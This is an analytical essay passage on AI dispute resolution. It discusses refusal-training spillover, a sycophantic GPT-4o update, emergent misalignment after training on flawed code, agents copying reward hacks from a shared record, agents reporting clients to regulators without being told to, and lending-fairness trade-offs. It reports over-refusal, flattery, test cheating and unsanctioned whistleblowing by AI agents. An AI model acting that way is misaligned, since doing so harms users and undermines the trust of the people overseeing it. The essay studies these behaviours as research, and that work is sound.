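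The wording of refusals in the training examples also affects how a model handles other requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained a small Llama model on 256 harmful requests. When each training answer opened with a stock apology and then gave an explanation, the model later answered only 39% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. With the apology removed, it answered 71%, and when the explanation named the harmful act, it answered 80%. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2% to 4% or 5%, depending on the test. It therefore helps if reviewers record a specific reason with each ruling, so that the developer can train on the reason as well as the outcome.

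Kim and Kim also tried attaching the apology only to requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model's answer rate on harmless questions containing it (about photography, for example) fell from 88% to 72%. The rate hardly changed for questions containing "drug", "kill" or "steal". Kim and Kim conclude that the effect follows the chosen word, but in their own figures the answer rate on questions about money fell from 60% to 42% whichever of the other four words they chose.

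These experiments use small models and fairly crude training, and commercial models do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model refused 0.59% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, against 0.40% for its predecessor. The change was larger in coding, where Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests, up from 76.6%, while its success rate on permitted security work fell from 97.3% to 91.6%. The two versions differ in many ways, so refusal training may not explain the whole drop. The trade-off is also not fixed, because Anthropic's larger Mythos 5 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and completed 99.6% of the permitted ones.

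Refusing more harmless requests doesn't in itself make a model safer. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. The Indian model Airavata did badly on both, refusing 41% of the harmless requests and complying with 12% of the harmful ones.

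### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Changes that each look good alone can also affect a model's other behaviour when a developer combines them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI gives its account of the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

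OpenAI trains its models on responses graded by several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and the result depends on how much weight each signal has. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change looked harmless on its own, as did each of the ten weakly linked settings, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

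The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update. The rollout finished on a Friday. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's written instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

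That rollback removed the whole update, including any parts that worked. A developer that trains on fifty rulings at once could also go back to the old model if something went wrong, but it would lose all fifty.

### Bad code and bad character

Refusal training makes a model too cautious, but other narrow training has had stranger effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it did things like praise Nazi ideology, give violent advice or assert that AI should enslave humans in 20% of its answers. The original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

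The same flawed code had no comparable effect when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, such as for a computer security class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the answers.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a likely mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared the model's internal activity before and after training and identified patterns that correspond to characters, including a "toxic persona" with an especially strong influence. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns in open models to web documents about villains and domination. Strengthening single patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned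 models brought the rate back nearly to normal. So the flawed code probably strengthened a character that GPT-4o had already learned from its earlier training data, rather than teaching it to be malicious from nothing.

Repair can take little training. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by training on a few hundred harmless examples. Adjusting the model's internal activity works less reliably. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a large Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering it towards honesty lowered the rate only to between 21% and 24%. Preventing the damage looks harder still. Betley and colleagues found that stopping the training early was not a simple remedy. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried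 different training schedules, but none both taught the narrow task well and kept the model's wider behaviour sound. A developer also has to notice the damage before repairing it, and tests of the code a model writes won't show changes in what it says about other subjects, such as the Nazis.

A developer carrying out a fair ruling would not train a model on concealed sabotage, so these experiments mainly show the risk of bad rulings. If reviewers mistakenly approved a set of dangerous medical answers and the developer trained on them, the model could also start behaving badly on subjects unrelated to medicine, whereas a court that wrongly acquits a careless doctor does not make people in other jobs careless. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

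### Confining the change

One way to limit spillover is to change less of the model. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, located the parameters most responsible for refusals on a given topic and edited only those, typically fewer than 5% of the total. Across six models and five topics, the edited models refused between 0.6% and 12.8% of harmless requests, compared with 22% to 68% under a common method that steers the whole model. The low rates are partly a result of tuning, because Kasliwal and colleagues capped refusals of harmless requests when choosing the strength of each edit. The method did worst on health and legal advice, where people disagree most about what a model should refuse. One edited model refused only 14% of the health requests it was meant to refuse.

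A ruling can also be put in a separate system. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 works alongside a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects restricted biology requests and sends them to a less capable model. The classifier has its own written rules, which Anthropic made very broad at launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company later rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests it diverted by about 85%.

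Retraining a classifier can affect other topics too. For example, a new rule about lab results may change its decisions about toxicology. But its mistakes only affect which requests it diverts, not how much the main model flatters people or how well it writes code.

### When agents copy each other

Rulings kept outside the model can still affect its other behaviour, because models respond to what they read. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents were told not to cheat the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone.

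Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The models' parameters did not change, so the cheating spread only through the record.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them cheated anyway. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system had accepted anything. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning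 about an accepted one.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials that showed it an accepted cheat.

A case repository is also a shared record. If a senior panel overrules a reviewer's answer to the second nurse, and the developer leaves that answer in the repository with the label "overruled", some agents may still follow it. Moving it to an archive that only people read is probably safer, although Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

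### An agent that finds a client's wrongdoing

Suppose a drug company uses an AI agent to summarise and file its internal documents, and the agent finds evidence that the company has been shipping expired medicine. The agent has a good reason to tell the regulator, because patients may be in danger. But the company gave it the documents to file, and if it sends them to outsiders on its own judgment, it may be acting on a misreading.

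Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *ToolAlignBench*, tested 12 models on 128 invented cases like this one, half with evidence of wrongdoing and half without. The agents' only task was to summarise and log documents, but they also had tools to send emails, export files and delete reports. In the cases with evidence of wrongdoing, Google's Gemma-3-12B contacted outsiders such as regulators or journalists 43.4% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did so in 0.3% of all its runs. Keluskar and colleagues link this low rate to training that puts the deploying company's instructions first. All 12 models are small or old by current standards, and the prompt let the agents decide when and how to use their tools, so the rates are a poor guide to what the newest agents would do.

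Gemma contacted outside parties 26.4% of the time overall, which implies that it also reported about 9% of the clean documents. If one document in a hundred showed real wrongdoing, roughly 95% of its reports would be false alarms.

The tests also revealed a likely case of spillover. Keluskar and colleagues ran a version of Gemma altered to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Its rate of outside contact in the wrongdoing cases was 6.9%, compared with 43.4% for the original model, although the alteration did not target reporting. The uncensored version of a Llama model showed no such drop.

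Suppose an arbitrator hears the regulator and the drug company and rules that the agent should have reported the medicine. The ruling may be right on the evidence in that case, but the developer's other clients will hear about it. Those with something to hide will keep incriminating papers away from agents, which will then find less wrongdoing. Honest clients will worry about false alarms and may hold back medical records or legal drafts. What agents should do with what they find therefore depends on how their actions affect what clients share with them.

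Lawyers' duties of confidentiality raise the same difficulty. But a client who distrusts one lawyer can go to another, whereas a developer may give thousands of clients the same model and change how it behaves for all of them overnight.

The conflict over the general rule on reporting is therefore interdependent, and whoever sets the rule has to set it together with the checks against false alarms and the developer's promises to clients. An arbitrator can still decide smaller questions, such as whether the agent broke the terms the drug company had agreed to or should have raised the matter with the manager who assigned the work.

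### When spillover is small enough

The safest rulings need no training. The company that runs the dead father's chatbot can suspend it without changing the model, and the developer in the builder's case can write a rule about criminal records for the chatbot to look up.

If a ruling does require training the model, the developer should test it before and after on four sets of requests: some like the decided case, some that resemble it but call for a different answer, some from cases already decided, and a broad sample of everything else. The developer should test the complete update, because OpenAI's changes looked fine one at a time. It should also keep the old version ready to restore.

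Separate rulings are reasonable if the new training leaves earlier rulings intact and does clearly less harm elsewhere than it prevents. Suppose that, in a test of 10,000 requests, training on the builder's ruling prevents 40 false accusations and causes 5 new refusals of harmless questions. The developer can go ahead with the training and add the 5 questions to the training set as distinguished cases. If the training instead causes 400 new refusals, the arbitrator has in effect ruled against 400 people, probably including the tenant, after hearing only the builder and the developer. The developer should then narrow the training or move the rule outside the model. If neither works, the ruling needs to go to someone who can weigh the builder's and tenant's interests together.

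Passing this test shows only that training on one case didn't change the model's behaviour in others. Clients would react to a reporting rule even if it changed none of the model's parameters.

The nurse's ruling is harder to keep outside the model than the builder's, because people hint at self-harm in so many ways that a search for similar cases will miss many of the hints. The developer will probably have to train the model on the ruling, and the test should include plenty of questions about doses from vets, pharmacists and worried parents.

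## Conflicts that appear only across many people

The developer in the builder's case needed a test of 10,000 requests to learn whether training on the ruling did more harm than good. The builder and the developer could not have learned this by discussing the one false reply. A conflict visible only in statistics may still be possible to settle case by case, because needing statistics to see a conflict does not mean that its parts are linked.

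A conflict is aggregate if deciding it well requires figures about many people. Many aggregate conflicts are not interdependent, and an arbitrator who has the figures can settle those one at a time.

### Everyone who might send the same message

A chatbot usually can't tell who is asking. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) includes an exercise in which the company's Claude models imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most of the senders are probably curious or want to avoid an accident. The answer is easy to find elsewhere and gives a poisoner little extra help, so Anthropic thinks Claude can probably say which chemicals to keep apart and why. It wants Claude to be more hesitant about a request for step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Because so many people with different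 intentions write to Claude, Anthropic describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices".

Suppose 100,000 people send a message and 10 of them are malicious. Let b be the benefit of an answer to each honest sender, and h the extra harm each malicious sender can do with it. Answering does more good than harm if 99,990 × b is greater than 10 × h, so h must be less than 9,999 × b. For example, if the answer saves each honest sender a minute, the chatbot should give it only if the harm each malicious sender can do with it is less than the loss of about a week of one person's time.

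The same calculation explains two of Anthropic's more surprising remarks. Anthropic says Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others. This makes sense when the harm that user could do is more than about a million times the benefit to each other user, as it could be with a biological weapon. Anthropic also says Claude can help with other tasks even if most of the people asking have bad intentions. If 60 senders in 100 are malicious, answering still does more good than harm when the harm from each malicious sender is less than two-thirds of the benefit to each honest one.

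The calculation's weak point is its estimate of the number of malicious senders. If there are 100 of them instead of 10, the limit on h falls from 9,999 times b to 999 times b. The developer can estimate this number better than an arbitrator can because, as Anthropic points out, a developer can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal. An arbitrator would have to order the developer to share those patterns.

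The sum is also open to a moral objection, because it lets many small benefits outweigh one terrible harm. Someone poisoned by a malicious user could fairly reply that the minutes other people saved don't justify the poisoning. A panel that agreed could count grave harms more heavily, or refuse to trade them against convenience at all, but it would still need the figures to know how likely those harms were.

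### Deciding one class of question at a time

The arithmetic also shows when to treat two requests differently. Suppose the 100,000 senders use two wordings, and most of the malicious senders use the one that asks for instructions.

| Wording | Honest senders | Malicious senders | Answer if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chemicals are dangerous to mix? | 97,998 | 2 | 48,999 × b |
| Give me step-by-step instructions | 1,992 | 8 | 249 × b |
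| Both together | 99,990 | 10 | 9,999 × b |

If h is 5,000 times b, a developer that treats the two wordings as one class will answer both. Answering the question but refusing to give the instructions raises the net benefit from 49,990 times b to 87,998 times b. A statement about who the users are can have the same effect as a change of wording. In one of Anthropic's examples, about medication, Claude should be more willing to answer if the business deploying it says it works with intensive-care teams, and more cautious if the business warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable.

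Each of these decisions requires statistics about senders, but can be made independently of the others. What the chatbot says about household chemicals doesn't affect what it should say about picking locks, and answering one honest sender doesn't leave less help for the next. A panel could therefore work through the classes of request in any order and build up precedents, using the statistics as part of its evidence.

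Malicious people can weaken this approach by rephrasing their requests. If all eight of those who wanted instructions switch to the innocent question, the limit for that question falls to about 9,800 times b, and refusing instructions stops only honest senders. Anthropic mentions a similar trick, in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. A panel that rules on one wording should therefore recheck the figures for similar wordings a few weeks later. The conflict becomes interdependent only if people switch wordings so readily that the limits have to be set together.

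### Three fair demands that cannot all be met

Suppose a bank has an AI system read loan applications, and plans to refuse anyone the system flags as likely to miss payments. To test the system, the bank first lends to everyone for a year, then compares the flags with what happened. The city has an east side, where work is scarce, and a richer west side, and 1,000 people from each apply. (The numbers are invented.)

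| | East side | West side |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 500 | 200 |
| Missed payments, and the system had flagged them | 400 | 160 |
| Paid reliably | 500 | 800 |
| Paid reliably, but the system had flagged them | 100 | 40 |

The base rate, p, is the share of a group who miss payments, which is 50% in the east and 20% in the west. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who miss payments. It is 80% on both sides, so a flag is equally reliable wherever the applicant lives. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people missing payments whom the system failed to flag, which is 20% on both sides.

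The false positive rate is the share of reliable payers whom the system flags. It is 20% in the east and 5% in the west, so a reliable payer from the east side is four times as likely to lose a loan as one from the west side.

The bank didn't cause this gap by careless design. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed that the four rates are tied together:

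FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN miss payments, and the system correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which here is one for every four. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N reliable payers gives the FPR. The result is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for the east side and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for the west side. If two groups have different base rates, a system cannot give them the same PPV, FNR and FPR unless every flag is correct.

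This was the central issue in a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program was biased against Black defendants, because it wrongly labelled them high-risk more often than white defendants. The company behind it replied that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups, and the formula shows that both sides could be right.

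Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar result for systems that give each person a score instead of a flag, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three demands:

- Scores should be calibrated, so that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 30% do miss payments.
- Reliable payers should have the same average score in both groups.
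- People who miss payments should also have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the system predicts perfectly. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If the average score is x for people who miss payments and y for reliable payers, then px + (1 − p)y must equal p. With x at 80% and y at 20%, the east side's average is 50%, which matches its base rate. The west side's average is 32%, although only 20% of people there miss payments. The only x and y that work for two different values of p are 100% and 0%, which is perfect prediction.

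### Why separate appeals miss the problem

If one reliable payer from the east side and one from the west appeal against their refusals, each can show payslips and old rent receipts, and may well win. But each file shows only one mistake, and neither shows the other 138 wrong flags or the number of reliable payers on each side. In ordinary use there is even less evidence, because the bank never learns which of the people it refuses would have paid.

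Appeals help the people who win them. If appeals corrected half of the wrong flags on each side, the false positive rates would fall to 10% and 2.5%. But a reliable payer from the east would still be four times as likely to lose a loan as one from the other side.

An arbitrator who noticed the gap and tried to close it one complaint at a time would keep facing new complaints. Suppose the arbitrator orders the bank to bring the east side's false positive rate down to 5%. The bank then flags east-side applicants only when their predicted risk is very high. It wrongly flags 25 of them instead of 100, but it also correctly flags only 275 instead of 400, so the false negative rate there rises to 45%. The PPV rises to 92%, so an east-side flag is now stronger evidence than a west-side one. A west-side applicant then complains of being denied a loan that an east-side applicant with the same predicted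 risk received. If the arbitrator restores a single standard, east-side applicants will have their original complaint again.

For the developer with two strongly linked safeguards, a balanced pair of settings at least existed. Here no set of rates meets all three demands, so the bank can't find one by ordering its decisions more wisely or taking smaller steps. The bank could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging another 120 people on the west side, but that would help nobody in the east.

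Some unfairness shows up in a single case. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested 18 language models that score the work of call-centre staff, to see whether details that should be irrelevant changed their judgments. Depending on the model, between 5.41% and 12.95% of judgments flipped. A worker with a bad score could ask an arbitrator to have the model judge the same call again with such a detail changed, preferably several times in case its scores vary by chance. This could show that the score depends on the detail, without statistics about other workers.

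### How much of the conflict can be avoided

The impossibility result matters less if some of the measures don't deserve equal weight. Suppose the bank's system looked only at whether an applicant had missed a payment in the past year. In both the east and the west of the city, 80% of applicants who had missed one would miss another, and 20% of those who hadn't would miss one. If 500 of 1,000 applicants in the east have missed a payment, and 100 of 1,000 in the west, flagging them gives false positive rates of 20% and about 3%. The system still treats any two people with the same record identically. On this view, the gap reflects how many people have a bad record, and a fair bank has no duty to close it.

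That argument is a good reason not to treat every gap in false positive rates as proof of discrimination. But it doesn't settle the matter, because the bank chose which record to look at. The bank might have identified many of the east side's reliable payers from several years of rent payments, and a bank that ignored those payments could still report the same PPV on both sides.

The right measure also depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the bank refuses loans to everyone it flags, the natural worry is false positives. If it offers them free debt advice instead, a wrong flag takes a few seconds of a reliable payer's time, and the worry is people in difficulty whom the system missed. Lawyers can argue about this for a particular use, and a ruling on loans need not bind a later case about advice.

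Better prediction also shrinks the gap. With a PPV of 95% and an FNR of 5%, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. More similar base rates would shrink it as well. If new jobs on the east side cut its base rate to 30%, its false positive rate would fall from 20% to about 9%, with PPV and FNR unchanged. But an arbitrator hearing a complaint against a bank can't order anyone to create those jobs.

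Work on language models suggests that developers can often reduce bias before they face a hard trade-off. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (2025), Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple studied gender bias about occupations. They found that by stopping the training of a model called Pythia-6.9b early, they could give up 1.7% accuracy on a language test for a 92.5% gain in fairness. Pythia is small and old, and the trade-off may be different for a current model. The evidence on model size is mixed. Patel and colleagues found that a larger Pythia made more assumptions about gender than a much smaller one, but in the call-centre tests larger models were generally fairer.

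These experiments measured kinds of unfairness other than the gap between the bank's false positive rates, so they don't contradict the mathematics. But they show that a developer can't excuse every bias by citing an impossibility theorem.

### What a court could decide

A judge who hears statistical evidence can see the pattern that is not visible in separate appeals. American courts have long compared outcomes between groups in employment cases, and the east-side applicants could bring a class action. The judge could order the bank to measure and disclose its error rates on each side of the city.

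The judge could also forbid choices that are worse in every relevant respect. In the call-centre tests, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 81.16% of the time and flipped 6.28% of its judgments, while the older GPT-4o-mini was right 79.45% of the time and flipped 10.91%. If those are the only considerations, an employer has no defence for keeping the older model, and the judge can reach that conclusion without weighing fairness against accuracy. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the three, at 83.22%, but flipped 8.45% of its judgments. To choose between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, the judge would need a statute or some other standard for how much accuracy to give up for a fairer system.

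A court can also set a minimum, much as the Dutch court did for emissions. It might rule that the bank may not refuse more than one in ten reliable payers on either side, and let the bank choose between a stricter standard for flags, better data and staff review. Evidence of how a wrongful refusal affects a family would be directly relevant to that limit.

Whatever the bank chooses, it has to test the whole system again. *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026), a software library with 33 measures of fairness and 14 methods of reducing bias, is designed so that a developer who changes a model to reduce bias then measures it again in the same way. With so many measures available, a court should also name the ones it cares about before the bank picks the one that makes its system look best.

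The system to test is the one that makes the final decision. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), Chaki, Gourru and Velcin had two AI agents negotiate for three rounds over hospital triage, the ranking of patients by urgency. Neither agent's own allocation was ethically adequate, but the one they reached together could meet fairness criteria that neither would have met alone, so anyone who examined only one agent would have misjudged the result. Chaki and colleagues don't think negotiation removes the underlying conflict. They connect that conflict to Arrow's theorem, a result in economics which shows that no method of combining people's rankings meets every reasonable condition at once.

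The bank must still choose how many bad loans to accept in order to avoid refusing reliable payers. In the example, the stricter standard for flags prevents the refusal of 75 reliable people on the east side and leaves the bank with 125 more bad loans. The statistics can't show whether that is a good trade. If the bank covers its losses by charging every borrower more interest, people who already had loans and took no part in the case will pay some of them. A legislature or a banking regulator can set the standard for flags and the limits on interest together, and decide whether public money should cover part of the loss.

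## What courts do with AI disputes taken one at a time

A legislature could decide how many reliable payers the bank may refuse, but many disputes about AI reach a judge before any legislature has acted. The judge must then apply general law about carelessness, contracts or copyright to a product that nobody had in mind when that law developed. Lawyers disagree about whether this is a good way to make rules for AI.

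### The argument for the common law

In *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Cuéllar, then a justice of the Supreme Court of California, argues that the common law already regulates AI and that it should. He describes the common law as a first draft of regulation for new technologies, from aviation to email.

The main concepts of negligence law adapt easily to new technology because courts can keep asking the same questions, even as the answers change. When a driver who relied on automatic steering hits someone, a court asks whether the driver took reasonable care, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether the carelessness was closely enough connected to the harm. In 1982 an Arizona court already had to consider whether a transport company should pay punitive damages for not using information technology to stop its drivers working excessive hours.

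A court can judge whether someone reasonably relied on an AI system only if it can learn something about how the system reached its answer. Cuéllar therefore proposes a standard called "relational non-arbitrariness". Its criteria are whether anyone can defend the decision with reasons, whether the system shows its user how complicated the question is and which values conflict, and whether the people involved can discuss the decision afterward. American courts don't always require this much. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court let a judge use a program's risk score in sentencing, although neither the judge nor the defendant could find out how the program worked. The court required only a written warning, and Cuéllar doubts that the warning does much to support deliberation.

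Cuéllar also concedes that a choice can be reasonable for one person and harmful when everyone makes it. One firm can sensibly rely on an automated tool to design a building, but if every firm relies on the same tool, a single flaw could weaken buildings everywhere. Cuéllar thinks negligence law can account for this, for example by accepting that a firm acted reasonably when it used less AI than its competitors. That protects the cautious firm, but it is harder to see how a court could blame the hundredth firm to adopt the tool, since its choice added almost nothing to the danger.

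Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that general law is usually better than new statutes about AI. Dickinson's reasons are that lawmakers cannot foresee where the technology is going, large technology companies will help write the rules meant to restrain them, and agencies find old rules hard to update. These are mostly reasons to distrust legislatures. Judges are no better at predicting AI, but a narrow ruling commits the law to less, so a wrong guess should do less damage.

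### How one case can distort a rule

Defenders of judge-made law usually argue that a real dispute shows the judge how a rule will work in practice. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), asks whether it instead misleads the judge. A ruling also sets a rule for many later disputes, and if the first dispute is unusual, that rule may fit the later ones badly.

Schauer draws on psychology to argue that a judge is likely to overestimate how many future cases will resemble the present one. People who have just lived through a hurricane similarly overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years, because the last one comes so easily to mind. Knowing about this bias may not cure it, since experiments show that a first example influences later estimates even when people know they should ignore it. Deciding the case is also a demanding task, and such tasks narrow attention, as when pilots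 busy with the controls fail to see another aircraft.

Schauer's example of *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) bears directly on false statements by chatbots. An Alabama official had won a defamation verdict that threatened the civil rights movement. The US Supreme Court, which had almost no experience of defamation law, ruled that public officials must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. No other country adopted the rule in the next forty years. Schauer says the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if someone had asked them for one about public figures, but he doesn't say theirs is wrong. An American judge hearing a politician's complaint about a chatbot would have to start from that rule, even though it is hard to say what a developer knew about a sentence that no person wrote.

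Emily Sherwin's *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply to Schauer, finds his warning about bias persuasive but suggests that his overall judgment of the common law may be too harsh. Schauer begins with a deliberately artificial model in which a judge makes a rule from a single case. The model omits later judges, who can distinguish or restate the rule. Legislators also act on vivid examples, often soon after a widely reported death. Schauer's objection is strongest when a court makes a broad rule in one of the first cases on a new subject. As he notes, a judge who recognises that a case is unusual can announce a narrower rule.

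### What the early AI lawsuits brought out and left out

*Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) applies Schauer's question to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It focuses on fourteen private lawsuits filed in American courts by October 2023 and finds good and bad in them.

Individual lawsuits give judges specific facts, which are easier to work with than a general fear about privacy. In *A.T. v. OpenAI*, for example, the plaintiff complained that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without consent, and described posting political views and technical advice online. A lawsuit may also draw public attention to a problem even if the plaintiff loses, and it may be the only practical option when a legislature is deadlocked.

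Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose information. *Walters v. OpenAI* is a libel suit over statements by ChatGPT, much like the builder's complaint. When OpenAI tried to move the case from state to federal court, the federal judge ordered the company to name the members of one of its corporate entities. OpenAI returned to state court instead, so the information stayed private. Legislators could still learn from the episode what to require companies to disclose.

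On the other side, Solow-Niederman worries about the influence of unusual facts. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty put one of its football photographs beside a generated picture in which a player's leg bends unnaturally, two players' arms merge, and a blurred Getty mark appears. The picture's ugliness might influence a judge's view of copying even if it has no legal importance. The mark matters mainly to Getty's separate trademark claim, which no other plaintiff in the group had made.

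Early cases can also have too much influence. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* concerned a legal search engine trained on headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. A ruling on headnotes could affect later cases about novels and photographs. Companies might treat it as permission to copy, or as a reason to abandon a product, before any court has considered their own conduct.

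The plaintiffs were a narrow group too. Many were established authors, artists or large companies, and most of the suits were in the federal district that includes San Francisco. People with privacy complaints have more trouble getting heard. In a suit against GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the judge dismissed the privacy claims because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the private information at issue.

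Solow-Niederman's first remedy is more litigation. If more kinds of people sued in more places, no single case would matter so much. Courts could also rule narrowly when a technology is new, and regulators could take up problems that the lawsuits reveal. More litigation should work well for independent disputes like the builder's and the dentist's. In an interdependent conflict, more plaintiffs would reveal more facts, but each judge would still decide one part of the arrangement while other judges changed the rest.

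### Suits over harm to particular people

Many of the newer suits are about what a chatbot said to one person. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, which began in November 2025, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a review by the law firm McGuireWoods, treats the suit as a test of product liability, the law on harm from unsafe products. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another case, in which parents say the chatbot drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

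To win, a plaintiff suing OpenAI for negligence generally has to show that the company owed someone a duty of care, breached it, and caused the harm by doing so. Three court orders from early 2026 deal with other matters.

The first brought a group of Californian suits before one judge in San Francisco. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve suits, and the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts thirteen. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Coordination lets them share evidence and argue common legal points together, such as how OpenAI designed and tested the model. Each family still has its own case and will have to prove what happened to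 its own relative, unlike in a class action, where a few named people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim.

The second order shows how separate those questions can be. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. A state suit is mainly about whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal suit is about whether it contributed to his. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the federal judge refused to pause the federal suit because the state suit might not resolve every issue in it. ChatGPT could have contributed to one death and not the other.

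The third was an emergency order for a woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her while it fed his delusions about her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), the judge told OpenAI to keep his account locked for about three weeks, until a fuller hearing. This is a straightforward example of case-by-case settlement because the order covers one account, the judge can lift it, and it doesn't change what ChatGPT tells anyone else.

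The question of causation passes Fuller's test in all these cases. Both sides can argue from chat records, medical histories and testimony from people who knew the user. One family's win doesn't weaken the next family's claim, at least while OpenAI can pay them all.

Whether a developer has a duty to warn is a more general question. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the court decided that a developer must tell the police when a user seems to be planning violence, that duty would affect novelists plotting murders and people who describe their anger to a chatbot instead of acting on it. As with the agent that found evidence of expired medicine,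 the right rule depends on how much people would still confide and how many false alarms the police could handle.

But courts do set duties of this kind. Cuéllar cites a 2018 decision in which California's highest court held that universities must protect students from foreseeable harm. That duty applied to every campus in the state, and no hearing could have included everyone it affected.

The people who sue are also a selected group. A user who got through a bad night by talking to ChatGPT has no reason to go to court. Judges who see only the cases where an answer did harm may therefore lean towards requiring too much refusal, whereas reviewers who hear only from people the chatbot refused may lean the other way. OpenAI has a commercial reason to tell the court about users its product helped, but nobody in the case has a duty to represent those users.

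### What the states' suits add

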